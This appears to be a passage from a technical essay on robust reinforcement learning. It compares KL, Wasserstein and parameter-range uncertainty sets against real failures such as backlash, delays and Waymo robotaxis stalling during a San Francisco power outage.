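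Hours of normal service can end abruptly when requests start arriving faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits are short at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but SFCTA says Waymo declined to give the ratio of staff to cars.

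If a dark traffic signal always slows the car, dark signals are easy to cover with a rectangular uncertainty set. The set doesn't link failures across signals, but its worst case is still the one in which every signal fails. A limit of one or two deviations per trip would exclude that case.

Slow answers are harder to include. How long a car waits depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation, which a model of one car at one intersection leaves out. In a test that switched off one signal at a time, cars would get prompt answers and pass. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, notes that some robotaxis in the gridlock blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

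As a repair, Waymo now lets staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars information about the common cause. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director saying that cars there need not ask for help at dark signals. This repair addresses only power cuts. In July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

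### Failures against uncertainty sets

The table below compares these failures with three common kinds of set. The balls are rectangular and have the same radius at every state. "Yes" means the set contains the shift at a modest size, and "only if large" means it does so only at a radius that makes policies conservative. The parameter ranges cover mass, joint inertia, friction and motor strength, each fixed during a run. The entries are judgements based on the examples in this and earlier sections, since nobody has measured them directly.

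| Failure | KL ball | Wasserstein ball | Parameter ranges | What the designer could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mass, drone near hover | Only if large | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Wrong joint inertia | Only if large | Only if large | Yes | Nothing |
| Torque limit that falls with speed | Only if large | Only if large | No | The torque-speed curve |
| Delayed commands | Only if large | Only if large | No | A queue of past commands |
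| Backlash | Only if large | Only if large | No | The gap's width and the gear's position in it |
| Contact that sticks or slips differently | Only if large | Only if large | No | A better contact model |
| Camera moved | No | No | No | The camera's position and angle |
| City-wide power cut | Only if large | Only if large | No | An outage variable and the queue for help |

The KL column assumes that the simulator has some noise and gives every relevant event a positive probability. Otherwise, most of its entries would be "no". For the power cut, suppose the nominal model gives a dark signal a probability of one in a thousand. The uncertainty set then needs a radius of 6.9 nats to include a model in which the signal is certain to be dark. A set that large also includes models in which any other one-in-a-thousand event is certain at every crossing.

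The Wasserstein ball suits the hovering drone because the drone's thrust hardly changes, so the wrong mass causes nearly the same error at each step. It is a poor model of backlash because it lets errors accumulate. If a motor can cross a 2-degree gap in one step, the ball must allow a 2-degree error at every step. At 50 steps a second, those errors could add up to 100 degrees in a second, while real backlash never puts the joint off by more than 2 degrees.

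No fixed kernel over current positions and speeds can describe delay or backlash. The balls can still cover them because a stationary policy's guarantee over a rectangular set also holds if the kernel changes at every step. A moved camera changes the observations but not the kernel, so its entry in the table is "no", as it is for the sensor faults described earlier.

The last column probably overstates how often one more parameter would be enough, because researchers mostly publish failures that they could explain, and an explained failure usually has a parameter that someone can add. The diagnostic test by Huang and colleagues also assumes that the robot is intact and that nobody disturbs the scene, so it excludes causes such as a worn gear or a passer-by.

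Short recordings add to this bias. If a fault occurs about once an hour, ten minutes of data has only a 15% chance of including it. Public fleets run long enough to encounter rare events, but their failures become known mainly when the robots block a street. The operator holds most of the data.
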